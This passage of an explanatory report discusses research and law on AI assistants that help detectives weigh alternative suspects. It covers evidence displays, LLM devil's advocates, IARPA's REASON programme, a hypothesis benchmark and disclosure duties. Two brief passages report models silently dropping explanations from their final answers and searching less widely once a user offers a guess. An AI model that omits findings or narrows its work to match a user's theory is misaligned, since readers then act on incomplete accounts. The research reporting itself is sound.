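People who saw the evidence on all three prices also did slightly better on a score that combined accuracy with confidence, and they took no longer. However, the advantage depends on how often the model is wrong. If everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right price, then at the rates in the table, people would get more answers right with the recommendation once the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. An agency might still prefer the evidence display if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice, as it often would before an arrest.

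The display did not protect people from misleading evidence. One house had sold for a high price, but the evidence favoured a medium price, and all the participants who saw it chose medium.

A second trial was less encouraging, with no sign that evaluative AI helped. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four workers earned more than the median income. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation, and some used evaluative AI, which let them click to see the evidence on each side. On an error score where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 0.25, people with evaluative AI averaged 0.23, those without help 0.20, and those with only a recommendation 0.17. These differences could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse.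 People with evaluative AI also took about 52 seconds per worker, compared with 41 for the other two groups.

Only 63% of the people who could open the evidence opened both sides for all four workers. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the workers, compared with 3.1 for people without AI help. They may have left the AI to do some of the thinking that the method was meant to encourage. Another group saw the evidence automatically and still did not do significantly better than people without AI help, so having to click was not the whole problem.

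Differences between the two tasks could explain the conflict. Kornowicz's model was only slightly more accurate than the unaided participants, and the question had two possible answers instead of three. Both trials put all the relevant facts on the screen, so they tested how people weigh evidence, not whether they find it. The models had learned their weights from records of many houses or workers. Nobody has comparable records of warehouse fires, so a language model would have to guess how likely an unknown van would be if the owner were guilty.

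### Models as devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever a group is about to decide. People assigned the role often don't believe what they are saying. A junior officer who argues against an inspector may also suffer for it later, a risk that doesn't apply to a language model.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of a language model to challenge majority opinion, with 96 people in groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who used an online chat to discuss decisions such as whom to promote. In one version, the model posted a challenge to the majority after every eight messages, usually phrased as a question. In another, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The others could not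 tell which challenges had come from the junior.

The model's own challenges improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. Juniors participated more when they had the private channel, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. A constable who doubted the inspector's theory might contribute more through such a channel but feel worse about it.

The experiment measured how people felt, how much they took part and how hard they found the task, not whether their decisions improved. The published findings on juniors' experience in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) have the same limitation. One junior welcomed the model because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but the average rise in psychological safety was not statistically significant. The paper also hypothesizes that constant criticism could overload a group until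 its members stop using the tool.

A model acting as devil's advocate in casework would need to search the file and cite the pages that do not fit the team's theory, because a good argument can be made without any contrary evidence. The warehouse team, for example, could answer a model's question about other suspects by saying it had considered them, and the van might never come up.

### The REASON programme

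Evaluative AI relies on the user to choose which explanations to examine. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has funded work on tools that would offer contrary evidence without being asked. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the tools would work rather like a grammar checker. As an analyst drafted a report, they would comment on the reasoning and point out relevant evidence the analyst had not considered, including contrary evidence, but they would not write the report themselves.

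IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) uses the case of Curveball to illustrate the need to bring out contrary evidence. Curveball was an informant who supplied nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities, and he had made it up. The agencies discounted or ignored evidence against his story and did not tell policymakers about the evidence that he was lying.

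A tool like REASON might have helped an analyst who had never seen the contrary evidence, but it would have helped less if the analyst had already seen and dismissed that evidence. It also could not have retrieved a warning that another office had kept out of the database the tool searched.

IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the technology and to have an independent team test whether the tools helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. The deployed assistants lack this kind of test. IARPA does not appear to have published any results, but that is not a sign of failure, because proposals were due in May 2023 and the work could run into 2027. IARPA said at the start that success was not guaranteed.

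### Models that run structured techniques

The main trials of ACH supplied the hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could come up with their own. They built 988 cases from documents such as research papers, company analyses and official accident reports, keeping the facts but removing the conclusions. Fifteen models proposed explanations to investigate, and another model compared their answers in pairs.

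Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked highest, above the explanations drawn from the experts' own documents. In the main ranking for accident investigations, only Sonnet beat the experts' explanations.

The researchers then let each model choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, before it answered. Overall, ratings rose for nine models and fell for six. For accident investigations, which most resemble detective work, 12 of the 15 models improved.

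| Model | Change across all six fields | Change in accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +193 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | +103 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | +27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | +32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −44 | −24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −9 |

About 345 points separated the best and worst overall ratings, so the smallest changes mean little. Opus lost most of its points on scientific papers, where the task required a single hypothesis and a longer list could not help. Its large overall loss is therefore a poor reason to avoid structured techniques in an investigation. The models that gained most in accident investigations mostly started with low or middling ratings, so an agency with a leading model should expect a smaller gain.

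Zhong and colleagues inspected the models' intermediate work and found several cases where a model had identified multiple good explanations but left some out of its final answer. A detective who read only that answer would not know about the missing explanations. Asking the assistant to list every explanation it considered, and why it dropped any of them, might help, but the benchmark did not test that instruction.

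The scores measure how well the facts supported the explanations, how varied the explanations were and how useful they would be for further work, but not how often a list included the true cause. The judging model's overall ranking closely matched that of human experts, but those experts came from biomedicine, finance and social science. Nobody told the models which explanation was the favourite, so the benchmark cannot show whether the techniques would still help after a detective had named a suspect.

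### Working practices

Detectives can also get better answers from an ordinary assistant, most simply by leaving the favoured suspect out of the request. Xiao and Yu found that some models search much less widely once a user offers a guess. But a neutral question will not hide the police's theory if the first twenty pages of the case file call the former employee "the suspect".

A detective with several suspects can ask the assistant about each one in identical wording. The answers will be easier to compare if the detective asks for evidence for and against each suspect's involvement, and asks how much of the file the assistant searched. The detective should not ask for a fixed number of points. An assistant told to give five reasons to suspect each of three people will probably find five for each, and lists of equal length make a weak case look as good as a strong one.

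Another practice is to record a first judgement before seeing the assistant's. Le and colleagues review studies in which this made people less likely to follow wrong advice. In one, people who decided first were 65% more likely to revise their answers than people who saw the advice at the start, although neither group was significantly more accurate. Radiologists who decided first used the advice less even when the AI was more accurate than they were. The practice seems to protect people's own reasoning, whether good or bad.

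Signing a note that names the employee could even entrench a detective's first theory. O'Brien found that students who expected to defend their view became more committed to it, and the detective may too. A note that gives a rough probability for each suspect might be easier to revise, but that is only a suggestion.

Forensic scientists control the order in which examiners learn about a case. In a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner records what the crime-scene print shows before seeing the suspect's print, and is not told facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession. The procedure is worth using because context changed examiners' judgements in experiments.

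The procedure suits narrow tasks, such as comparing hairs or checking a translation, better than whole investigations. A confession is irrelevant to whether two prints match, but a detective has to consider the confession when investigating the case. A detective who formed the theory also cannot be shielded from it.

The remaining method is to use a second reviewer who has not heard the first conclusion. Suppose two reviewers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the second reviewer always follows the first, their agreement is right only 80% of the time. The FBI examiners in the Mayfield case were closer to following the first conclusion than to judging independently.

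Two people who read the same one-sided summary will both miss what it leaves out, so the second reviewer needs the original file. Reading it takes time, which is scarcest in minor cases. In England and Wales, as Calder and colleagues explain, the police can decide for themselves whether to charge less serious offences, so these cases may reach court without a prosecutor approving the charge.

### The warehouse file from first note to review

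In the warehouse case, the detective could first write down that the former employee seems the most likely culprit and that the owner or a stranger is possible. The detective then gives the assistant the whole file and asks who could have set the fire and what evidence there is for and against each person. The assistant names the employee, the owner and the driver of the unknown van.

Next, the detective runs the same search on all three and compares the results. As in the earlier matrix, the insurance and the van help distinguish between them, but the phone record does not.

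The detective then asks which fact would most change the ranking. The result of the earlier matrix depended on the van, so the detective should trace it before making an arrest. Meanwhile, a colleague who has not heard the theory reads the original file and ranks the suspects. If the rankings differ, the two compare the evidence behind them before either changes their ranking.

| Step | How far researchers have tested it |
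|---|---|
| Record a first view before using the assistant | Tested in other fields. It reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on good advice |
| Ask without naming a suspect | Tested on models with scripted prompts, with large benefits for some models |
| Run the same search for every suspect | Proposed |
| Show the evidence on each suspect side by side | Tested on members of the public in two trials, with conflicting results |
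| Look for the fact that would most change the ranking | Proposed for assistants. Related instructions have helped people and models in number puzzles |
| Have a colleague review the file without the conclusion | Supported by experiments on forensic examiners, but apparently untested with AI assistants |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Each step could help on its own but add little after the others, since most of them are meant to address the same mistake.

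### Why the methods might fail in practice

The sequence could easily become a formality. An officer who has already decided on an arrest could run the search on the owner, paste the result into the file and carry on. A supervisor who checks only that the search took place would be satisfied, but would learn more by asking what the officer did next. If the searches for other suspects never lead to a phone call or a visit, they are probably not affecting the investigation.

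Alternatives also take time to check, so the warning in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* about convincing but wrong hypotheses matters in practice. If an assistant suggests eight hypotheses and each takes three hours to check, that adds 24 hours of work to a shoplifting case. Officers can save time by starting with quick checks that could change the ranking, such as looking up the van's number plate. They could also require each alternative to cite something in the file. This would remove pure speculation, but also any explanation for which the police had not yet collected evidence, so it may be too strict for a murder investigation.

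Users may also reject what the assistant finds. A detective prone to selective adherence could dismiss an assistant's case against the owner. The insurance document should be harder to dismiss, so showing the detective the original page may work better than arguing. This is a reason for assistants to show their sources, although not every citation can be trusted.

None of these objections justifies one-sided questions, since a neutral request takes no longer to type. The case for the slower steps depends on the stakes, and is much stronger before a murder charge than before a caution.

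### What the law requires

Several legal duties have a similar purpose to this sequence, though no law described here prescribes it. In England and Wales, under the code of practice to the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, investigators should pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. What is reasonable depends on the case.

A detective can ask an assistant for the evidence against the former employee, but would break this duty by asking nothing else and never following up the van. The duty belongs to the investigator, so the summary's failure to mention the van would be no defence. It also covers evidence outside the file, so even a perfect search of existing documents may not be enough.

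The same Act requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the accused. They cannot do this reliably if the police have given them only a summary of the evidence for guilt. An officer who uses an assistant to prepare the case would need to run a separate search for material that helps the defence and check the results against the file.

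American law focuses more on evidence the state already has. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court added that prosecutors have a duty to learn of favourable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. Good faith is no excuse, so a prosecutor who relied on an incomplete AI summary could break the rule without meaning to.

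The Brady rule has two gaps. It does not generally oblige the police to look for evidence they do not have, so it would cover the camera footage in the warehouse file but not a witness whom nobody had interviewed. It also covers only material evidence, which usually means there is a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the result. A prosecutor has to judge this before trial, when an early theory can make contrary evidence look unimportant. Prosecutors who use an assistant would be safer asking it for everything favourable to the defence and having a person read the results and judge what is material.

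Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include some used for assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, examining asylum claims and deciding eligibility for public benefits.

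Awareness may not be enough, since it wasn't enough for the students in Skitka's flight simulation. Article 14 also does not specifically cover selective adherence, so a detective trained only on its wording could learn to doubt the assistant when its output contradicts their theory but not when it supports it. To serve the rule's purpose, users would need to practise on cases where the assistant's support for a theory was misleading.

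The rule may not cover some assistants. The Act has an exception for certain systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, and a developer might argue that a summary tool does no more than that. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and British police and asylum caseworkers are outside the EU. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency needs to confirm which date applies.

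Rules on records affect whether anyone can later discover that an AI was asked a one-sided question. California's law on AI-written police reports, which took effect in January 2026, requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on. A defence lawyer who obtained the first draft could see what the officer had added or removed.

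In England and Wales, the 1996 Act's code already requires the police to retain material that may be relevant to an investigation, including draft witness statements that differ in content from the final version. A draft statement from an AI tool seems to fall under the same rule. It is less clear whether the code covers prompts, but a detective who uses an assistant to search a large file would be wise to keep the exact request, the full answer and a list of the documents searched. Without the request, a later reader of the warehouse summary could not tell whether the assistant had found nothing against the owner or the detective had never asked it to look.
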